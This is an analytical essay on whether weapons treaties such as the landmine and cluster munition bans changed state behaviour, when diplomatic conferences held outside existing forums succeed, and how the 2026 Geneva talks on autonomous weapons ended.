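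Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and none of the five belongs to the convention. Cluster munitions were also used in northern Mali in May 2026. Mali does belong to the convention, but researchers could not determine who used them. Reports that Israel or the United States had used cluster munitions in Iran remained unverified.

More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. In late 2025 Landmine Monitor listed 12 that still made them or reserved the right to, all outside the treaty. It named only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as likely active producers. It also reported signs that companies and individuals in Ukraine were making antipersonnel mines.

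Cluster munitions still have more producers than landmines do. Eighteen countries outside the convention make them or reserve the right to, and researchers found evidence of new production in nine, including Poland and Romania. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but according to Mines Action Canada (2026), Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense.

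### How much did the treaties cause?

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The countries with the least need for mines found it easiest to give them up, and the public campaign behind the Mine Ban Treaty was changing policy before the treaty existed. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, four years before Canada proposed a treaty. The treaty therefore deserves only part of the credit that Human Rights Watch (2024) gives it for "the virtual end to transfers" of mines.

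Stockpile destruction is better evidence, because destroying usable weapons costs money and few armies do it without a reason. Finland's army wanted to keep its mines, and the country stayed out of the landmine treaty until 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. In October 2026, after leaving the treaty, Finland planned to buy a million new ones from domestic producers for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). Finland seems unlikely to have destroyed the first million without a treaty to join.

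*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a case study from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), complicates this by tracing Finland's reversal to political changes in the United States and at home, to demographic and economic conditions, and above all to new judgments about Russian strategy and tactics after the invasion of Ukraine. So the Finnish government may have thought in 2012 that it could manage without mines. Both explanations can be true. The treaty gave Finland a reason to act on an optimistic view of Russia, and the government changed course when its view of Russia changed.

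The cluster munition treaty also seems to have changed what Britain did. British diplomats defended the M-85 submunition almost to the end of the Dublin talks, yet Britain had destroyed its whole stock of cluster munitions by the end of 2013.

Figures for countries outside the treaties need more careful interpretation. Campaigners once estimated that states outside the Mine Ban Treaty held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and now estimate under 50 million. Most of the difference comes from correcting the figure for China, which campaigners had assumed held 110 million mines until it said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million.

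New use of antipersonnel mines by governments has fallen more clearly. Around 2001, campaigners suspected as many as 15 governments of laying them in a single year, compared with five in the latest report. But several wars ended in that time, including those in Angola and between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and governments at peace have little reason to lay mines.

Clearance depends heavily on donors. The largest in 2024 were the United States, Germany and the European Union, and the United States never joined the treaties. When it froze foreign aid in February 2025, clearance of cluster munitions stalled in several regions, and later cuts reduced the work in Afghanistan, Iraq and South Sudan. Many affected countries can't meet the treaties' clearance deadlines without foreign money, and no treaty obliges the United States to provide it.

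### American policy outside the treaties

The United States is the best-documented case of a country that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty but changed its behaviour.

| Year | American policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Stops exports |
| 1998 | Clinton sets a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the army finds alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops the goal but promises to give up mines that do not switch themselves off |
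| 2014 | Obama limits use to the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump lifts that limit |
| 2022 | Biden restores it |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinds the 2022 policy |

The United States has not laid antipersonnel mines on a significant scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped producing them in 1997. For about two decades it came close to complying with the Mine Ban Treaty, which it had refused to sign. Supporters of the ban attribute this to stigma: using mines had become embarrassing even for governments that could legally do so.

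I expect stigma to influence states most when they have little military use for mines, and the American record fits that. The United States spent those years fighting far from home, mostly on the offensive, where mines obstruct an army's own movement. It kept an exception for Korea, where it thought they would help. When Ukraine needed to slow Russian infantry in late 2024, the Biden administration approved two transfers of mines under what it called a "limited exception", according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. A year later Hegseth undid the remaining policy with a memo, which is far easier than leaving a treaty.

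American restraint on cluster munitions was weaker from the start. In 2008 the Pentagon said that after 2018 it would use only types that left no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. The United States made at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions*. Some apparently crossed Germany, which is a party to the convention, though parties disagree about whether the convention allows such transit.

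Another planned delivery would test whether Bulgaria, also a party to the cluster munition convention, complies with it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, using private companies that include a Bulgarian one. The convention forbids Bulgaria to help anyone acquire the weapons.

The wider norm has not collapsed. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that were not parties to the cluster munitions treaty, voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it. But the United States voted against the resolution for the first time since it began in 2015, joined only by Russia. Voting for the resolution requires little of a government, so the American change of position is probably more informative than the number of votes in favour.

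### Why Russia's neighbours left

| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 February 2026 |

These were the first withdrawals from either treaty. Of the five states, only Lithuania had joined the cluster munitions convention.

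A state withdrawing from either treaty must give six months' notice and a full explanation to the other parties and the UN Security Council. No body decides whether the explanation is good enough. The five governments cited the "security situation in our region". They had watched minefields slow attacking armies in Ukraine. Russia, which had never accepted the ban, was laying mines there in large numbers.

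Mark Hiznay, who edits the landmine report's policy chapters, replied that clearing the land and helping new victims can take decades after a war ends. The five governments could accept this and still prefer the mines, because they were comparing those long-term harms with a Russian occupation.

Five states have left a treaty with 166 parties. All five are NATO members that share a land border with Russia, and Norway is now the only such member still in the treaty. The states that left had the most immediate military use for the weapon. The remaining parties have mostly continued to comply, but they give up less by doing so.

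The withdrawals also complicate matters for the remaining parties. Sweden and Finland plan to defend their region together, but Sweden interprets its duties under the Mine Ban Treaty strictly, and FOI expects this to be a particular problem for their cooperation. The treaty has no article on joint operations that would help them.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the landmine treaty as its neighbours did, because it was already at war. In 2025 it instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension.

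Other parties rejected Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally, according to the Counter-IED Report. At a meeting in Geneva that December, which Ukraine did not attend, the parties agreed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They asked Ukraine to stay engaged with them and imposed no penalty. Many of these governments were arming Ukraine or paying to clear its land. Ukraine received $252 million for mine action in 2024, a third of all international funding for such work.

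The rule against leaving in wartime therefore kept Ukraine legally bound by the treaty, while countries that feared they might be attacked next could leave because they were still at peace. The rule has not stopped Ukrainian forces from using mines, but it may matter after the war, when Ukraine will still be obliged to the other parties to destroy its stockpile and clear its land.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

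Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on treaties of all kinds in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the scientific journal PNAS. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better-designed studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not.

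The review also compared the design features that negotiators can choose, and found that only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more through social pressure and shared norms than through slow legal processes.

Part of this fits the two weapons bans. Neither has a court or automatic penalties, Greece missed its deadline by more than 17 years without punishment, and American policy changed with political pressure while the law stayed the same. But the average result is weak evidence of whether these two treaties worked, because trade agreements, pollution limits and weapons bans have different aims, and studies can only count what someone has measured. A study of casualties might find that the Mine Ban Treaty had failed, even though 55 million stockpiled mines have been destroyed.

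Comparing members with non-members can also mislead about a treaty's effect. If stigma restrains non-members too, the two groups will behave alike and the comparison will miss the effect. It will overstate the effect if the countries that join never wanted the weapon. Both seem to have happened with landmines, and I don't know of a way to fully separate them.

The finding on enforcement also leaves out states that would refuse to join a treaty with penalties. Governments tend to accept penalties where they already expect to gain from cooperation, as in trade, so enforcement may partly be a sign that a treaty would have worked anyway. Mexico opposed inspections even for a landmine ban it strongly supported. Greece might never have joined a treaty strict enough to punish it in 2008.

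## Under what conditions does an outside conference succeed?

An outside conference can be called a success if it adopts a treaty, or only if the treaty then changes what states do. A condition that helps a conference adopt a treaty can be useless for changing what states do, so the two outcomes are worth testing separately.

The best-known list of conditions comes from a 2022 comparison by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic of the negotiations that banned landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. They found four traits in all three: a common purpose, decisions by vote, a clear deadline and wide participation. They wanted governments to copy the pattern for autonomous weapons, which gave them a reason to look for one.

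### The four traits and the reasoning behind them

When delegates share a purpose, they can start on a treaty's details without first arguing over whether to have one. In the landmine and cluster munition processes, states had to endorse a declaration of the shared aim before joining the negotiations. For the nuclear ban, the General Assembly's mandate set the aim. An Austrian ambassador who worked on the ban said the "high unity of purpose" among the negotiating states was a key reason they finished quickly. Governments that don't share the aim can stay away and join the treaty later.

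Voting works mostly as a threat, since only the nuclear conference held a final vote. Human Rights Watch also argues that, although every state has the same veto under the consensus rule, a powerful state can use it freely, while a small one may hold back for fear of alienating an ally. This is probably right for most small states, but it doesn't fit governments with few allies to lose, such as Iran, North Korea and Syria, which blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013.

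Deadlines stop opponents from winning by delay. Human Rights Watch puts the three negotiations at seven to 15 months from launch to adoption, though the cluster munitions talks took 18 months counting from Norway's announcement rather than the first meeting. But a deadline does little by itself: work on a UN plastics treaty began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026), and governments are still negotiating.

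Wide participation brings in people who know the problem, such as deminers and survivors, and gives affected countries a say. It can also include states that have something to give up. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two thirds of the producers and users. An American negotiator on landmines was critical of the presence of campaigners and reportedly called the landmine talks "a free for all".

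The first and last traits are in tension, because an entry declaration is meant to keep some states from voting. Human Rights Watch accepts that the absence of major military powers shifted attention from their concerns to the majority's. "Inclusive" therefore has a narrower meaning here than most people would expect, since only states that already accept the aim can participate fully and the rest are observers. That may still be a sensible way to write a ban.

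Other conferences also succeeded without most of the four traits. The naval powers in 1922 and the nuclear powers in 1963 held no votes and admitted few other states, and the Ljubljana conference of 2023 worked by consensus after a twelve-year campaign. The traits describe how a large group of states can write a ban over the objections of a few, but outvoting those few doesn't help if the treaty is worthless without them.

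### Why governments take up a cause

Human Rights Watch studied causes that had already reached a negotiation, but most causes never do. In *The Politics of Advocacy*, published in World Politics Review, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asks why some issues attract global attention and others don't. Part of the answer is that a few large organisations choose which issues to take up. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, argued that a full Human Rights Watch report on killer robots meant far more than a press release, because it committed resources and suggested that the organisation intended to lead a coalition. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Red Cross prioritised depleted uranium, which armies use in armour-piercing shells, and no treaty process followed.

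Once a cause has backers, a failing forum can be useful to them. Carpenter argues in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* (World Politics Review) that campaigners go to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to recruit allies, not to convert the states that will block them. Its meetings bring the world's specialists on inhumane weapons together, and campaigners get to know sympathetic diplomats and hear the opposing arguments. When the talks fail, they have a list of friendly governments and someone to blame. In 2006, 25 states signed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions, which provided such a list, and Norway used it within weeks.

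The failure of an existing forum is not enough to produce an outside conference. When the CCW's review conference of December 2021 agreed to little more than further talks on autonomous weapons, Carpenter predicted that the next meeting on a treaty would not be in Geneva. But formal talks have continued there since. In the same article, Carpenter wrote that there was still no government that cared enough to lead a separate process and had "deep enough pockets" to sustain it.

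Scholars differ on why a government would volunteer to host such a conference. Garcia (2015) attributed treaties like the landmine ban to altruism. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that ambition to lead and the prospect of praise moved the early supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans. Petrova also argues that such bans can gain support *because* great powers oppose them. A middle power gets more credit for completing a treaty that the United States said would fail than for signing one that the United States had already approved.

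Praise can also start a process earlier than the usual theory predicts. Political scientists often suppose that a new standard spreads quickly only after about a third of states accept it, but Canada's first meeting in 1996 and Norway's in 2007 each had the support of only about a quarter of the UN's members. These two cases fit Petrova's view. However, both had a rich and determined host, so it is hard to tell how much of the early growth came from praise and how much from the hosts' money and effort, such as Norway paying for plane tickets.

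Carpenter also cites Petrova for the idea that campaigners must stigmatise the states that block a treaty. Deciding by consensus makes this easier, because everyone in the room can see who objected. But stigma only works on governments that care about criticism. Britain did in 2008, and gave up weapons it had defended for years, but Russia seems not to, and has repeatedly blocked talks on autonomous weapons.

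### Definitions, victims and military value

Success also depends on how easily the weapon and the objection to it can be defined. An antipersonnel mine is a physical object with one obvious effect, and campaigners could explain the problem in a sentence. Cluster munitions took longer to define because some states wanted exemptions. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer found that critics could object to autonomous weapons on several grounds, according to World Politics Review. One objection is that the weapons may kill civilians, and another is that no machine should choose to kill anyone. These objections lead to different treaties, and opponents of a treaty can exploit the disagreement.

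Visible victims helped in all three cases that Human Rights Watch studied. But blinding laser weapons had no victims when states banned them in 1995. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on what the lasers would do to soldiers' eyes, and delegates could imagine blindness without seeing a casualty. The United States, the main opponent of a ban, changed its mind and obtained a narrow text covering only lasers designed to blind permanently. With US support, the CCW adopted the ban by consensus, so states did not need an outside conference.

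This suggests that an injury people can easily imagine may be enough to build support for a treaty, even without real victims. It also suggests that leaving a forum addresses one specific problem, a powerful objector that will not change its position.

Low military value is the most disputed condition. A common realist view holds that states ban only weapons they don't need. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, rejects this and argues that campaigners challenged the military case by its own standards, using laws of war that armies already accepted. For example, the field study from Lebanon made it much harder to call the M-85 submunition acceptable.

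So military value is partly open to argument, and campaigners can win that argument, though perhaps not permanently. Petrova wrote before any state had withdrawn from either ban, and the five countries near Russia that have since left the landmine treaty had heard all the humanitarian arguments. The realist view seems too strong as an explanation of which treaties states will adopt, but better at explaining which ones they will keep under threat.

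### What makes behaviour change

Adam Bower, another political scientist, has focused on what happens after a treaty takes effect. In *Norms without the great powers*, Bower (2015) argues that a treaty can put social pressure on states outside it as well as on its parties, even when no leading power supports it. The main case is the landmine ban, and Bower cites American restraint as evidence.

A later book by Bower compares the landmine treaty with the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Great powers opposed both. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, Bower finds that both treaties changed states' behavior, the landmine ban more so, and considers three explanations. First, the court requires more extensive changes, though Bower doubts that complexity explains much by itself. Second, governments give up more sovereignty to the court, since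 a foreign judge may try their officials. Third, the court relies on states' resources, which gives powerful governments ways to obstruct it. It has no police and must wait for a government to arrest a suspect, whereas outsiders can monitor the landmine ban with field researchers and an annual report.

The last explanation seems the most useful for planning a treaty, because negotiators can act on it by choosing duties that parties can carry out, and others can check, without a great power's help.

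Bower's evidence is weaker on how far the pressure extends. The landmine ban was a fairly easy test of the theory for the United States, which had little use for mines outside Korea, although Bower calls it a hard case because it limits a weapon that armies actually used. Bower also concludes that going ahead without the great powers did no net harm to either cause. That is plausible for landmines, but nobody can know what treaty the conference might have produced if it had waited longer.

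### Conferences that failed and conferences nobody called

All of these explanations rest on mostly the same few treaties. Human Rights Watch chose three negotiations that produced a text, Petrova studied two of those three, and Bower compared two treaties already in force. A trait shared by every success may not explain why they succeeded, because failed conferences may have shared it too. Human Rights Watch also compares its cases with the deadlocked CCW, but this shows what is wrong with the CCW, not how often conferences outside it fail.

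The record probably also makes outside conferences look more effective than they are, because governments are careful about when they use them. Norway announced its process only once Sweden had gathered supporters. A foreign minister who expects few governments to attend won't call a conference, and the abandoned idea leaves almost no trace.

In 1927 President Coolidge called a naval conference in Geneva to extend the limits agreed in Washington five years earlier. France and Italy declined to attend. The United States, Britain and Japan talked for about six weeks without agreeing on a treaty, because the British wanted many light cruisers to protect their trade routes and the Americans wanted fewer, heavier ones. The method had worked in 1922 with the same three navies and a willing host, but in 1927 no procedure could have produced a bargain that both the British and American navies would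 accept.

Some proposed conferences have never taken place. States have discussed a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, since the 1990s, and Pakistan has blocked negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament since 2009. Some governments have suggested negotiating elsewhere, but none has done so, presumably because a treaty without Pakistan and India would leave out two of the states it is mainly meant to bind.

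The political climate may matter too. The three bans date from 1997, 2008 and 2017. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, is subtitled "Strategies for campaigning in challenging times". If the bans depended on a friendlier climate, a process that copied theirs exactly could still fail now.

### A hundred countries that have stayed in the plastics talks

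The UN plastics negotiation is the closest current parallel to the CCW in 1996 or 2006. Rounds in Busan and Geneva both ended without agreement (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). About 100 countries want the treaty to limit plastic production, but the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit (KSL, *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*). The European Union has said it can't accept a treaty that deals only with waste.

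The plastics talks do badly on all four traits. States disagree on the treaty's purpose. The draft rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but delegations never settled whether that provision applies, so in practice they have worked by consensus. The talks have long overrun their two-year timeline. Participation has also narrowed. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that the chair restarted the deadlocked talks in informal meetings of delegation heads, and that some supporters of a strong agreement complained of exclusion.

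In early December 2026 the dispute was over a negotiating guide by the chair, Julio Cordano. It includes wording that delegates could use to exclude plastic production, or just production levels, from the plastics treaty, and it states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Most plastic comes from oil and gas, but Cordano told reporters that "derivatives" here does not include plastic products. Juan Carlos Monterrey, who has negotiated for Panama, said the document "takes us further from a treaty". Campaigners had made the same complaint about an earlier version in August, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026).

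After the plastics treaty talks in Geneva collapsed in August 2025, some campaigners urged willing states to leave and write their own treaty. More than half of the UN's members want limits on plastic production, twice the share that supported Canada's landmine talks or Norway's cluster munitions talks at the start. Yet no government appears to have offered to host a separate conference.

One reason is that the UN talks have not failed conclusively. Delegates meet again in Nairobi in March 2027, and Cordano thinks a deal is possible then. A government that walked out now would take the blame if the round collapsed. As long as there is always another round, the talks may never fail conclusively, which helps the states that prefer no treaty.

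Plastic production is also harder to limit by treaty than landmines, because a landmine ban helps the countries that join whatever their neighbours do. If 100 countries capped plastic production, factories elsewhere could expand and sell to them. The group could restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but importers would pay more and exporters might retaliate. It isn't clear how many of the 100 would accept those consequences, which are much more serious than those of signing a statement in favour of limits.

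If these countries did leave, their case would be a better test of the four traits than another weapons ban, because there are enough of them and the existing forum has failed, but their treaty would cost much more.

### A fossil fuel conference that lost its host

Supporters of a faster move away from fossil fuels went outside the UN after oil producers had used consensus for years to weaken texts at the UN climate talks. Colombia and the Netherlands hosted a conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Konferenz von Santa Marta plant Ausstieg aus fossilen Brennstoffen* (2026) reports that Colombia called it the start of a "new global climate democracy", and concludes that it ended with more tasks than final results.

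The delegates at Santa Marta had no treaty to negotiate, so the meeting was not a diplomatic conference. Colombia had joined a group of mostly small states that want a fossil fuel treaty, but the Netherlands had not. The participants agreed on a direction but set no date for a treaty, whereas those at the 2007 Oslo meeting on cluster munitions had set one.

By November 2026 Colombia had withdrawn from the coalition it helped found, which may be explained by the change of president in August. PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026) reported that the other members were continuing and intended to present national plans at the UN climate talks in Antalya. Ireland and Tuvalu will host a second conference in 2027, with events in both countries, according to The Irish Times' *Cop31* (2026). The Antalya talks collapsed over fossil fuels, KSL reports,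 so the coalition can point to another failure of the UN talks when it recruits members.

Colombia's exit suggests that deadlines also reduce the risk of a change of government disrupting the process, a benefit Human Rights Watch doesn't discuss. The landmine and cluster munition processes each produced a text within 18 months, so neither went through many elections. A slower process needs several committed governments, as the Ljubljana treaty had. The fossil fuel coalition has at least found two new hosts.

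### Cases against conditions

The entries below are judgements, and a reasonable reader could reverse several of them. The nuclear ban, which came from a General Assembly conference, is included for comparison.

| | Navies 1921–22 | Navies 1927 | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear ban | Plastics | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For adopting a text** | | | | | | | |
| Common purpose | partly | partly | yes | yes, in vague words | yes | no | yes, but no treaty planned |
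| Voting possible | no | no | yes | yes | yes | disputed | no treaty text to vote on |
| Deadline | no | no | yes | yes | yes | missed | none for a treaty |
| Wide participation | no | no | yes | yes | yes, without nuclear powers | yes, but narrowing | among the willing |
| Simple definition | yes | no | yes | after exemptions | yes | no | yes |
| Visible victims | no | no | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly |
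| Failed forum to point to | no | no | yes | yes | yes | not conclusively | yes |
| Willing host with money | yes | yes | yes | yes | UN | UN | yes, after a change of hosts |
| *Text adopted* | *yes* | *no* | *yes* | *yes* | *yes* | *not yet* | *none attempted* |
| **For changing behaviour** | | | | | | | |
| Cheap to give up | no, but a race cost more | no | for most | for some | not for owners | no | no |
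| Works without the main objectors | no | no | largely | largely | hardly | partly | partly |
| Outsiders can check it | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| *Behaviour changed* | *until 1936* | *no treaty* | *yes, mainly among parties* | *yes, mainly among parties* | *little so far* | *no treaty* | *no treaty* |

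## Will talks on autonomous weapons leave the UN framework?

Talks on autonomous weapons have not left the UN framework yet. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to continue the talks in Geneva until 2028, without deciding whether the result will be legally binding. Most of the governments at the meeting had wanted to start negotiating a treaty. After similar disappointments in 1996 and 2006, Canada took the landmine talks outside the CCW and Norway did the same with the talks on cluster munitions. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to follow their example.

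### Twelve years in Geneva

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Their review conference in December 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend and which decides by consensus.

The group's task grew slowly. In 2019 states agreed on guiding principles, which affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to the weapons and that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them (Blanchard, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*). In December 2021 the CCW told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 the CCW asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the possible contents of an agreement.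 This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to its chair, the Government of the Netherlands, and the CCW hoped for a result by the end of 2025.

By then the CCW was struggling to hold ordinary meetings. In a *Working paper* (2025), Australia and nearly 50 other states protested against attempts to exclude observers. Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

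The expert group took the full three years. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The report describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening, but leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. This account of the text comes from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents.

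According to the same report, the agreed elements tell states to:

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to switch the weapons off;
- guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had mostly restated general principles. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second proposal had wide support but was left out of the final report. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement as positive news, while campaigners criticised leading countries for delaying, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

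### The General Assembly votes but does not take over

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. The consultations let the 65 or so UN members that do not belong to the CCW state their views.

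On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports. The United States and Israel had not opposed the resolution two years earlier, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

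The Assembly could have used that majority to call its own treaty conference. Instead, the resolution sent the question back to the CCW, where any of the five opponents that belonged to the convention could block agreement.

### Seven states ask for 25 days

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol. Delegates would meet in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal named no specific bans and would have built on the elements agreed in September. Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument* lists four of the seven as sponsors of the failed 2006 proposal on cluster munitions.

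On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A day later Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that his draft provided for 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

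The United States answered on 4 November with a proposal for a non-binding document. It argued that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The proposed mandate would have run for five years, with a first version of the document due by the end of 2029.

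### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, urged delegates by video to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

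By the middle of the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes them more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Russia contended that existing law already covered the weapons. It cited an earlier paper where it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

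Schialer's plan for a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how the wording then changed behind closed doors:

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiating a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | the same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
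| Friday afternoon | negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | a plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", by consensus |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

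Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The talks ended just before 5 a.m.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of the details are second-hand, but the main account has support elsewhere. On Friday evening The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) named Russia among the countries that were stalling and reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. The American role in the final hours is less clear. The United States had openly opposed a treaty mandate, yet Løvold's account of the objections after two o'clock mentions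 only Russia. The final document does not name the states that objected.

Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" is a little puzzling, because the two o'clock text would have preserved its veto and left open whether the instrument would be binding. Perhaps Russia thought that agreeing to negotiate would concede that existing law was not enough.

### What the group must now produce

Under the final document, the expert group is to write an instrument by consensus, which 日本時事新聞 paraphrases as being "of a nature not prejudged". The instrument should set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states can implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. The group's report will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

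| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | non-binding document | first version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the annual meeting, which runs from 10 to 12 November, and the full report is due at the 2028 meeting. The CCW's support unit also gains one full-time staff member. The delegates have 20 days of meetings over two years, which is less time than the seven states wanted for 2027 alone.

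The conference did little else. Its members never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, could not agree on the introductory part of their declaration, and did not formally review how the convention was working, which is the usual purpose of a review conference.

### Did the talks collapse?

The Guardian reported that the UN talks on autonomous weapons had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Campaigners mostly agreed. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of Lex International called the decision to hold more talks "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but thought the size of the majority sent a strong signal.

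The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

The Swiss view has some merit. Under the previous mandate the group only had to assemble elements, and now it has to write the instrument itself, in two years instead of three. However, the CCW had already told the group to "elaborate" "possible measures" in 2021, and five years later it told the group to "elaborate" "an instrument". The talks have progressed, but weapons developers can easily move faster.

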